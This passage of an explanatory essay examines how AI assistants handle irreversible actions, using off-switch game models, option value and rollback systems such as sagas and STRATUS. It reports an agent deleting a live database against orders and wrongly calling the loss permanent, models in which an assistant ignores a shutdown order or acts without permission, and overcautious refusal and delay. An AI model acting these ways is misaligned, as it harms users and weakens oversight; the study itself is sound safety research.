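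Even so, irreversible actions are rare enough to cause trouble for a good detector. Suppose Ana's assistant takes 10,000 actions, 80 of them irreversible. Suppose also that it recognises 95% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These assumed error rates are generous.

| | Irreversible | Not irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant warns Ana | 76 | 496 | 572 |
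| Assistant says nothing | 4 | 9,424 | 9,428 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Only 76 of the 572 warnings are right, or about 13%. The detector flags only one harmless action in 20, but harmless actions are so common that false alarms outnumber correct warnings by more than six to one. After a few dozen false alarms, Ana may start clicking "yes" without reading, and then the correct warnings won't protect her. For half the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

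Real agents may be much less accurate. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 held back on 79% of the tasks it should have declined and 18.8% of the others. At those rates, Ana's assistant would stop for 63 of the 80 irreversible actions and for about 1,865 harmless ones, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. The test wasn't a sample of everyday office work, and deciding when to stop isn't quite the same as recognising what is permanent. But nothing in the test suggests that the 5% in the example is pessimistic.

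The assistant can make more of its warnings correct, without getting better at judging actions, if it stops warning about actions that only read information. If these make up 6,000 of the 10,000 actions, a 5% false alarm rate on the remaining harmless actions gives 196 false alarms, and 28% of the warnings are correct. However, the assistant then misses leaks that start with an innocent-looking visit to a web page.

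The share of correct warnings also rises when irreversible actions are more common. If one action in ten were irreversible, 950 of the original detector's 1,400 warnings would be correct, or 68%. But most of those 950 might concern routine emails that Ana wouldn't want to be asked about.

### Calling a recoverable loss permanent

An assistant can also believe that an action can't be undone when it can. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and found that it worked.

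This account comes from Lemkin's own posts at the time and concerns one agent on one platform. But the error is easy to understand, because the agent had to predict what a feature of someone else's software would do and stated its guess as a fact.

If the assistant wrongly calls an action permanent before taking it, Ana has to do little more than answer an unnecessary question. The same mistake after the action can do far more harm. If she believes that a folder is gone for good, she won't search the recycle bin, phone the hosting company or stop her staff from saving new files over the old ones. When the bin empties thirty days later, the folder is permanently lost.

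When an assistant is deciding whether to act, it should treat a doubtful case as irreversible. Once it has acted, it should treat any loss as recoverable until someone has tried every plausible way to recover what was lost, and it should first make sure those options stay available. Telling Ana what it has tried would also help her more than giving her a verdict. If it says "I looked in the recycle bin and found nothing, and I haven't contacted the hosting company", she knows she can try the hosting company next.

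### Where foresight is good enough

An assistant can predict well whether an action can be undone when the answer hardly depends on the circumstances. Listing the files in a folder leaves them unchanged, whatever drive they are on. If the assistant renames a private file and has a note of the old name, it can be confident of changing the name back a minute later. It can be just as confident that nobody can unshred a document or make a client forget a message. Sufi's ratings matched the existing labels most often for tools at these two extremes, which is consistent with this pattern, although his review is weak evidence.

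Knowing that a sent email can't be undone doesn't tell the assistant whether Ana would regret sending it. Predicting whether something can be undone is more useful for actions such as deleting folders, editing shared files, changing settings and cancelling bookings, because the answer varies from case to case. The type of action is a poor guide, but the assistant can often find out by checking whether the bin is on, reading the cancellation terms, seeing who else is working on a file, or practising restoring a copy. Its prediction is then about as reliable as the check, and holds only until someone changes what the assistant checked. It should check again before each deletion that matters, because Ben may have switched off the bin since the last check.

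An assistant is least able to predict whether an action can be undone when the outcome depends on what people do later, or on a long series of steps by several people and assistants. It cannot check a setting to learn whether a client is about to open a message, or whether Ana will notice that a folder is gone before the bin empties. It can only estimate the odds, so it would be safer to assume that the action is permanent and consider whether it is still worth taking.

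## What it is worth to wait and ask

An assistant that has to assume an action is permanent can still weigh its probable gains against its possible losses. That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the assistant knows more. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out what waiting is worth.

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the economist Claude Henry analysed irreversible decisions with uncertain benefits. Fisher (1997) later set out the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it now. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, and by then will know how much each use is worth.

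An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future benefits with their averages and picks whichever option looks better today. Fisher admits that he had done this himself. Option value is what the owner gains by choosing after the facts are known instead:

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

Here *P* and *D* are the future benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average benefit if the owner learns *P* and *D* before picking the better use, and the second is the benefit if the owner has to pick knowing only their averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the information.

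Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Starting now yields 2 − 1 = 1 on average, which is better than never starting. Someone who waits until the return is known goes ahead only if it is 4, which yields 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But a later gain may be worth less. If delay reduces every gain to a fraction β of its size, waiting yields 1.5β on average, so it is better than starting now only if β is above two thirds.

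Option value isn't always the largest consideration. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than estimating what the forest was worth.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. But if Ana's assistant leaves the old folders alone for a month, it will know no more about what she meant by "old", so it has to ask her.

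### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her but has only a probability distribution for *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off. If she judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Compared with the robot's best choice without asking, asking gains

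Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This has the same form as option value, except that the choice is between acting and not acting instead of between developing and preserving. The human's answer provides the information, much as the mentor's answers did in learning theory.

Suppose there is a 97% chance that deleting an archive would be worth £10 to Ana, because it saves storage, and a 3% chance that it would cost her £200. Now suppose there is a backup, so a mistaken deletion would cost her only the £5 it takes to restore the archive.

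| | No way back | Someone can undo a mistake for £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | £3.70 | £9.55 |
| Ask first | £9.70 | £9.70 |
| Gain from asking | £6.00 | £0.15 |

Without a backup, deleting at once looks worthwhile because it brings an expected gain of £3.70. Asking first adds another £6 by removing a 3% chance that Ana loses £200. With a backup, asking adds only 15p. If answering a question costs her about £1 in time and attention, the assistant should ask when there is no backup and delete without asking when there is one, even though it is equally unsure of her wishes in both cases. At that cost, it should ask about the permanent deletion if the chance that she would mind is above 0.5%, and about the reversible one only if the chance is above 20%.

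Asking can also allow a careful assistant to take an action it would otherwise avoid. If there were a 10% chance that Ana would mind the permanent deletion, deleting without asking would lose her £11 on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask should leave the archive alone. Asking first would gain her £9 on average, because she would say yes nine times out of ten.

The backup also makes asking less valuable because the assistant can learn from a correction instead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts what an assistant learns from being corrected as part of the value of acting. Its formula suits a deletion that can be undone, because if Ana notices and complains, the assistant learns what her answer would have taught it. She may complain about a permanent deletion too, but by then the deletion has cost her £200.

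The assistant may be able to find the answer without asking her, for instance by searching her old emails. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for missing information or pay a fee to ask a person. In the paper's example, the agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

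An agent should ask before it does anything permanent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision to someone else can help most before the agent commits to an action, and may help less as side effects accumulate. The models that cancelled a flight before mentioning the contradiction in the request raised the problem too late.

### When asking gains nothing

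Asking is a waste of time if the answer can't change what happens next. According to the OECD, nobody gains by waiting if they can't learn what they don't know. If Ana knows no more than the assistant about whether a former client will return, her answer is just another guess. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more exactly that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how much its later actions are worth. Permission matters here because Ana may want to decide about her parents' photographs herself, even if the assistant is almost certain what she will say.

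Ana's answer is also worth little if she can't judge the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. Adults make mistakes too, so suppose Ana gives the right answer about the permanent deletion with probability *r*, whether or not the deletion would be good for her. Asking is then worth 9.7*r* − 6(1 − *r*) pounds, which is more than the £3.70 from deleting at once only if *r* is above about 62%. If she approves everything without reading it, asking has the same result as acting, apart from the time it takes.

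For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from asking is

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her answers closely track what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

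Even someone with perfect judgment may lack a fact that the assistant has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an assistant's help to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

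| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that wants only what is best for her will sometimes act without permission.

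The assistant has no reason to bypass her if it can tell her which code it has. She then approves only code that matches her system, and the average is (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So Ana can answer "Shall I delete the old folders?" much better if the assistant adds that the drive has no recycle bin and that twelve of these clients have come back before.

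The assistant may also fail to ask because it is wrongly certain. If it is sure that Ana wants the archive gone, the two terms in the formula for Δ are equal and it expects to gain nothing by asking. The question would still be worth £6 to her, since her wishes don't depend on the assistant's confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of *U* loses nothing by asking a perfectly rational human, but has a reason to bypass one who sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

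Making an assistant doubt everything doesn't solve this. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait for approval but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Language models can make a rough version of the calculation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models assign probabilities to what a user might want, predict the answers to possible questions, and ask only if the expected gain outweighed the burden of asking. On tasks that included flight choices and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities come from the same model that may have misread the user. If it puts the chance that Ana would mind at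 0.03% instead of 3%, a question worth £6 appears to be worth 6p.

A model may also judge that it should ask the user and still not do so when acting. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which uses 156 invented scenarios, every model asked the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, so agreement with the labels may not reflect what other users want. That problem affects the gap between judging and acting less, because the gap compares each model with itself.

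### A fragile result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant their game to show why an assistant would accept being switched off, as well as when it should ask. That conclusion depends heavily on the game's assumptions. Garber and colleagues note that later work has relaxed several of them. Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking carries no penalty.

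Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to switch off. It now knows that this action is bad, but if it switches off, it can never propose the other, which might gain 1 in each of up to 99 remaining rounds. It therefore does better to ignore the order and do nothing until the next round, when it can make another proposal.

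Freedman and Gleave found that a small change fixes this. If the human can also answer "not that, but stay on", the assistant can infer from an order to switch off that none of its other actions is worth taking. The fix fails if the assistant thinks the human often gives the wrong order, which is likely when she has to evaluate long plans. She could approve one small step at a time, but then she has to answer far more questions. If there is a penalty for each question, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

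In the paper's examples, an assistant that ignored an order to switch off usually paused or sought more information, and was unlikely to go ahead with the action the human had just rejected. For Ana, a pause or a question is much better than losing the archive. But her assistant may still ignore an order, so the formula is more useful for deciding when it should ask than for guaranteeing that it will obey.

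### When waiting does the damage

In the off-switch game, doing nothing is always worth exactly 0, but outside the game, opportunities expire. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits and sometimes means losing the chance to act. Delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

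Suppose the assistant can take an action with the same odds as the permanent deletion, but only until midnight. If it asks and Ana doesn't reply in time, she gains nothing. Asking is still better than acting at once if the chance of a timely reply is above 3.7 ÷ 9.7, or about 38%. If someone could undo a mistake for £5, the chance would have to be above 98%.

Sometimes inaction destroys something. Max Harms, who co-wrote the paper with the open refrigerator, gives a similar example, in which an assistant finds a candle burning in an empty room. The assistant blows it out, because its principal can relight the candle if he wanted it lit, but nobody can restore the wax if he left it burning by mistake. It then tells him, in case he had a reason that can't wait. This works for most candles, but not for one that he lit in memory of someone and meant to burn all night.

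Harms thinks the preference for reversible actions follows from a deeper aim, keeping the principal able to correct the assistant, and that this aim often permits or requires irreversible actions. In his most extreme story, the principal orders the assistant to sacrifice him to save five other people. The assistant checks repeatedly that he understands the choice, and then obeys.

Illness can make waiting far more dangerous. Suppose a patient writes to her assistant that her throat is swelling and she can't breathe properly, and then stops replying. She may die if the assistant waits for her permission to call an ambulance, whereas she would only lose an evening if it called one she didn't need.

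The candle and the ambulance are fairly easy cases because the worse permanent loss is clearly on one side. Sunstein argues that a strict rule of taking precautions against irreversible harm gives no guidance when acting and not acting both risk such harm, because it forbids both. In climate policy, for example, the OECD notes that governments may never recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but that the warming that happens while they wait for better science may be irreversible too.

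Sunstein's objection defeats the strict rule, but we can still compare the losses. Suppose Ana is on a long flight, and her right to renew her office lease expires at midnight. The assistant can't reverse either choice. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants to stay. Renewing would cost her £6,000 if she wants to leave, and letting the lease lapse would cost her £15,000 in moving expenses and lost work if she wants to stay. The expected loss is 0.2 × £6,000 = £1,200 if the assistant renews and 0.8 × £15,000 = £12,000 if it doesn't, so it should renew.

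The assistant could badly misjudge how likely Ana is to want to stay and still choose well, because renewing is better unless that chance is below about 29%. Even with no idea of the odds, it could see that the worst result of renewing is less bad than the worst result of letting the lease lapse. It could still choose wrongly if it misjudged the losses, for instance if it didn't know that Ana was about to close the firm and would struggle to pay even £6,000.

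The assistant should also look for a choice that keeps both possibilities open. Sunstein himself thinks flexibility can be worth paying for, as long as the price reflects how large and how likely the losses are. If the landlord will extend the deadline by a day for £200, Ana can land, read the message and decide for herself. Her answer would save the £1,200 she can expect to lose if the assistant renews without asking, so the extension is worth paying for. But if she will be out of reach for a week, the assistant would learn nothing from an extra day, so it should save the £200 and renew.

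## Making more actions undoable

Ana's assistant has to be careful with the old folders because her drive deletes them permanently. If someone sets up the drive so that deleted files can be recovered, the assistant no longer has to predict whether a deletion is permanent, and misreading her does much less harm. This approach is attractive because it works even when the assistant doesn't understand her. When the assistant replaced her scanned letters with searchable text, it saw no value in her father's handwriting, but a backup would have kept the scans.

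### Ana's drive and outbox

A snapshot records everything on a drive at one moment. If the drive takes one every hour, Ana can go back to the latest and lose at most an hour's work. The software can save space by storing only what has changed since the last snapshot. If it keeps 24 hourly snapshots, 30 daily ones and 12 monthly ones, 66 snapshots reach back a year. If a years-old folder vanished in January, Ana could still find it in one of them in June. But a letter that existed for only ten days in January might have been created and deleted between two monthly snapshots, and she could not recover it.

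With a grace period, deleting a folder only hides it at first, and the drive erases it later. This needs less storage than snapshots, but it doesn't help if the assistant saves a blank page over a letter, because that isn't a deletion. The delay also has to be long enough for someone in the office to notice the mistake. A 48-hour delay like the one Railway introduced would give Ana two working days to notice a folder deleted on a Tuesday, but if it were deleted at six on a Friday evening, the delay would run out before she came back on Monday. Paper can have a grace period too. If boxes for the shredding firm spent two months on a shelf first, Ana would have time to find her parents' wedding photograph.

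Ana can't take back an email once a client has read it, so any delay has to come before the assistant sends it. The assistant can save the email as a draft, which waits until Ana approves it, or schedule it to go out later unless she stops it. Suppose she checks her outbox every four hours and the assistant finishes messages at random times. With a one-hour delay, she has a chance to see only a quarter of them. A four-hour delay lets her see them all, but a client with an urgent question then waits four hours for an answer. It would be better to send routine replies almost immediately and leave a notice addressed to all clients as a draft.

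The assistant can also rearrange a staging copy, a duplicate of the drive that nobody else uses, and Ana can look at the result before anyone changes the real folders. For a mailing, it could send all the letters to her own address first. Staging protects her only if the assistant can't reach the real drive from the copy. Crane's agent was working in staging and still reached the live database.

Finally, Ana needs a backup that the assistant can't delete. Otherwise one mistaken command could destroy both the folders and the backup, as nearly happened to PocketOS. She should therefore store it with a different company, under a password that the assistant doesn't have.

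### Undoing a task with several steps

These measures are less help with a task like booking a trip, which changes records at several companies that Ana doesn't control. Software engineers often handle such tasks with a method from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) described it in *SAGAS* as a way to stop long tasks from holding up short ones. A database usually locks the records a task is using until the task ends, so that nobody else sees or changes half-finished work. If the task takes hours, everyone else who needs those records waits for hours.

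Their solution is to split the long task into steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and release the records after each one. The programmer pairs each step that may need undoing with a compensating step, so *C*₁ undoes *T*₁, and so on. They call the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees that it will either complete every step or, if it has to give up after step *j*, run

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

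The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the assistant creates a folder, puts a contract in it and gives a client access, it should remove the access first, then the contract, then the folder.

A compensating step reverses one action and keeps later changes, rather than restoring the old record. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, the assistant books Ana a seat, making 41, and three other people then book. Cancelling Ana's seat should leave 43 bookings. Resetting the database to 40 would wipe out the other three, just as restoring Ana's price list wiped out Ben's products.

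*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to AI agents, using a trip to Berlin and Cologne as its main example. Suppose Ana's assistant is booking a similar trip from London and finds that the flight home is full. The prices in this example are invented.

| Step | Compensating step | What Ana still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Book flight to Berlin | Cancel it | £60 fee |
| Book Berlin hotel | Cancel it | Nothing |
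| Buy train ticket to Cologne | Return it | £40, because the ticket is non-refundable |
| Book Cologne hotel | Cancel it | £110 for the first night |
| Book flight home | None, because the booking failed | Nothing |

The assistant cancels the Cologne hotel, then the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight. Every compensating step works, but Ana has lost £210 and has no trip. Suppose the assistant had also emailed a client in Cologne to say she was coming, and he had moved another meeting to see her. The assistant can send him a second email, but he may not get his original meeting back. Garcia-Molina and Salem similarly suggest following a letter sent by mistake with a second letter explaining the problem. They also concede that a step that fires a missile may be impossible to undo.

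The assistant could have avoided most of this by checking for a flight home before it paid for anything, and by writing to the client last. It could also keep the bookings it has made and look for another way home. If flying home the next morning costs £80 more, including another night's hotel, Ana is better off paying that than losing £210. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow a program to retry a failed step or try an alternative instead of cancelling everything.

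Compensating steps can also fail. If a bug stops the assistant from cancelling the hotel, retrying will probably fail in the same way. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second method ready or asking a person to fix the problem, which they call inelegant but practical.

### Rollback in AI agents

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, keeps a log of what agents have done, which steps depend on which, and how to compensate for each step. They want the log outside the language model because models lose track of earlier events, which would make them poor at undoing actions such as bookings. In one of their tests, a model had planned for a driver to reach an airport at 12:40. When news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00, the model had him set out for the airport again.

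The March 2025 version of the SagaLLM paper describes tests on four planning problems, including a family dinner and a wedding. It reports the results case by case and gives no recovery rate. The problems also involved schedules rather than real bookings, so the results don't show how often an agent can back out of a partly booked trip.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that repairs faults in cloud services, which run websites and other software on large groups of computers. One agent finds the fault, another diagnoses it, and a third tries to fix it with up to 20 commands. The system then compares the severity of the problem before and after, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If severity has risen, a fourth agent undoes the recorded changes, starting with the latest. For example, if a bad repair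 raises severity from 15 to 30, the undo agent returns it to 15 and the system tries something else.

STRATUS forbids or replaces commands that it can't undo. When an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. This is the same idea as Ana's grace period, and the agent doesn't have to know that deletion is dangerous.

With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one set of tests, compared with six for the best rival. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

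| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 of 13 |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first cleaned up after its previous attempt. The difference was large, though the sample was only 13 problems. In a second set of tests, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, eight of them by restarting parts of the service. Restarting worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may not work on real faults.

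These figures count repaired services, not successful undos. STRATUS assumes that undoing a failed repair restores the earlier state exactly, and Chen and colleagues admit that this is hard when a change affects outside systems. Their guarantee that severity never rises also doesn't cover the period during an attempt, and a customer who used the service while severity was at 30 would have noticed the problem.

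*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts an agent's outside effects before they happen. The agent can make a refundable booking at once, and the software cancels it if the task fails. When the agent tries to send an email, the software reports the message as queued and sends it only when the whole task is ready to finish.

They tested this by running each method on 500 cases in which a task failed before completion, so an email announcing success would have been wrong. An ordinary saga sent the wrong email in 400 cases, because it acts first and compensates later. A method that returns to a saved state and runs the task again sent it in 200. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that succeeded. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool, which suggests that the improvement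 comes from holding the message back and is not unique to Atomix.

In another test, agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop while the researchers made 30% of tool calls go wrong. With Atomix, agents completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Returning to a saved state worked about as well, with 16 tasks completed, and the other methods managed at most two. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme fault rate, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed in an ordinary shop.

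Most agents have nothing like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 provided any way to roll back a mistake, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with little from agents in real use.

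### A task that succeeds by mistake

All three systems respond to signs of trouble that software can detect, such as a full flight, a broken constraint or a new alert. A value-inference error may produce no such sign. If Ana's assistant deletes the folders of dormant clients, every command succeeds and the drive still works, with more free space than before. A severity score like the one in STRATUS would improve. Atomix would hold the notice about new terms until the mailing was ready, then send it to her largest client along with everyone else. Mohammadi and colleagues rely on a separate program, which developers can attach, to check whether an action makes sense.

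So Ana still has to notice the mistake herself, though rollback gives her more time to do it. A short report would help, particularly at the start of the grace period: "I've hidden 140 folders, including 12 for clients who have come back before, and the drive will erase them on 30 June." The assistant could also work out how to undo an action before taking it, and tell her, for example, that cancelling the trip will cost £210. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and STRATUS for not setting out the recovery steps in a form that someone can check in advance.

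Holding effects back also depends on knowing which ones to hold. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong emails. Someone still has to predict which tools have permanent effects, though they can do it once for each tool instead of leaving it to the assistant every time.

### What rollback can't reach

*Cordon* (2026), which describes another such system, points out that software can only delay, check or compensate for effects that outsiders can see. Even a perfect queue eventually has to send its messages. If a task ends with two emails and the second fails to send, the first has already gone. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software outside the email services can't prevent this.

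Backups can make leaks more likely, because every copy is another place information can leak from. And the more thoroughly Ana protects herself against mistaken deletions, the harder it becomes to delete anything on purpose. If a former client asks her to erase his records, for example, a year of snapshots will keep them for another year unless someone removes them there too.

When several people share the drive, someone may rely on a change before it is undone. STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, so nobody builds on a repair that it may undo. In Ana's office, that would mean locking Ben out of the price list until she had checked the assistant's work. Sagas avoid this lock, but they let Ben use a half-finished result, and Garcia-Molina and Salem don't try to warn people who have seen something that the system later cancels. A longer grace period gives Ana more time to notice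 a mistake, but it also gives Ben more time to rely on it.

### Whether undo makes people careless

If Ana knows that she can restore any folder, she may stop reading the assistant's lists. To some extent she should, since checking takes time and mistakes now do less harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes ten folders a year. If a backup recovers 90% of them, she loses one instead of ten. If she checks less and mistakes triple to 30, she loses three, which is still fewer than the ten she lost without the backup. The backup would leave her worse off only if mistakes rose more than tenfold. But she might also start checking emails less, and a backup can't unsend them. If wrong emails triple as well, all the extra ones do permanent damage.

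The experiments with SagaLLM, STRATUS and Atomix don't test whether people behave this way, but STRATUS shows how undo changes the way software works. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems in the first set, and at least five times on more than 30%. Its first plan worked on only two problems out of 13, so its success depended on being able to undo mistakes and try again. Trial and error is reasonable in a test system where failed attempts leave no trace, but an assistant that handled Ana's clients this way would annoy several of them before it found the right approach.

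Undo also fails occasionally, and a careful assistant should allow for that. In the earlier example, there was a 3% chance that Ana would mind losing an archive worth £200 to her, restoring it cost £5, and a question cost her £1. If the backup fails with probability *q*, asking first is worth

0.03 × [5(1 − *q*) + 200*q*] = 0.15 + 5.85*q* pounds

The assistant should therefore ask only if *q* is above about 15%, so even a fairly unreliable backup is good enough. If the archive is worth £20,000, the assistant should ask unless the chance of failure is below about one in 700. Ana can't know that her backup is that reliable just because the software reports success every night. She would have to test it regularly by restoring folders and opening them, and even a few dozen successful tests couldn't establish a failure rate that low. For her most valuable records, she should keep a second independent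 backup or have the assistant ask anyway.

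## Whether preferring reversible actions makes assistants too timid

A backup protects Ana's folders, but much of what she asks for has no effect until it leaves the office. Someone has to send the letter, order the paper, or merge the program fix into the live version. Nearly every useful task ends in a commitment like these, so an assistant that avoids commitments may do the preparation but leave out the step that makes it useful.

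Suppose Ana asks her assistant on Monday to chase an unpaid invoice. It finds the invoice, checks that no payment has arrived, looks up the right contact and writes a polite reminder. Because nobody can unsend an email, it leaves the reminder in her drafts, where she finds it on Thursday. She would have had her money sooner if she had taken two minutes to write the email herself. The assistant was overcautious because it delayed when she would have preferred it to act.

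How often this happens depends on how developers make an agent prefer reversible actions. They can reduce its reward when it closes off options, add a check before it uses its tools, or give it written instructions about what to weigh.

### Penalties for closing off options

In 2018 and 2019, researchers tried to build a preference for reversible actions into the reward that an agent learns to maximise. They used gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares where an agent moves one square at a time. This work predates today's assistants, but it defines the timidity problem precisely.

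A flat ban on irreversible changes fails because some tasks require them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are permanent, but only the eggs have to be broken to complete the task. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid making the omelette, however much someone wants it.

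They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which becomes *r* − *βd*. Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures what the agent has disrupted, and *β* sets how much disruption counts. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by walking through the vase but not the value of the omelette. Their measure of disruption is called relative reachability:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

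In this formula, *s* is the state after the action and *s*′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could reach from *s*′ but can't reach from *s*.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route, and so did an agent with a fixed penalty for making the starting state unreachable. Both routes incur that penalty, because although the agent can push the box back from the right, it then ends up on the wrong side of the box. The relative reachability penalty was larger for pushing the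 box into the corner, which makes many more states unreachable, so the agent with that penalty took the longer route.

Suppose each folder on Ana's drive is either kept or gone for good, and nothing else about the drive counts. Every deletion then halves the number of states still within reach, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 for deleting one folder, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Deleting a single worthless folder incurs half the maximum penalty. If every deletion earns the same reward, any *β* low enough to let the assistant delete one folder lets it delete all 140, because each deletion adds less to the penalty than the one before. The penalty would therefore either make the assistant too timid to delete anything or fail to stop it from deleting everything. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people, but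 then the assistant again has to know what Ana values.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worry that designers may correct a mistaken reward only after a factory robot has broken expensive equipment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

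adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for extra goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose two extra goals are worth 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 3 and 5 if it acts. The values change by 3 and 1, so the penalty is 4, or 0.4 after dividing by 10. At the experiments' usual *λ* of 0.67, this subtracts about 0.27 from the action's reward.

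Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, so they contained no information about what the agent's designers wanted. With just five of them, the agent still reached its target without wedging a crate in a corner. This suggests that an agent can keep useful options open for people it doesn't understand. But random goals would probably not protect the handwriting in a letter from Ana's father, because hardly any goals depend on it, whereas many goals on a grid of a few squares depend on where the crate is.

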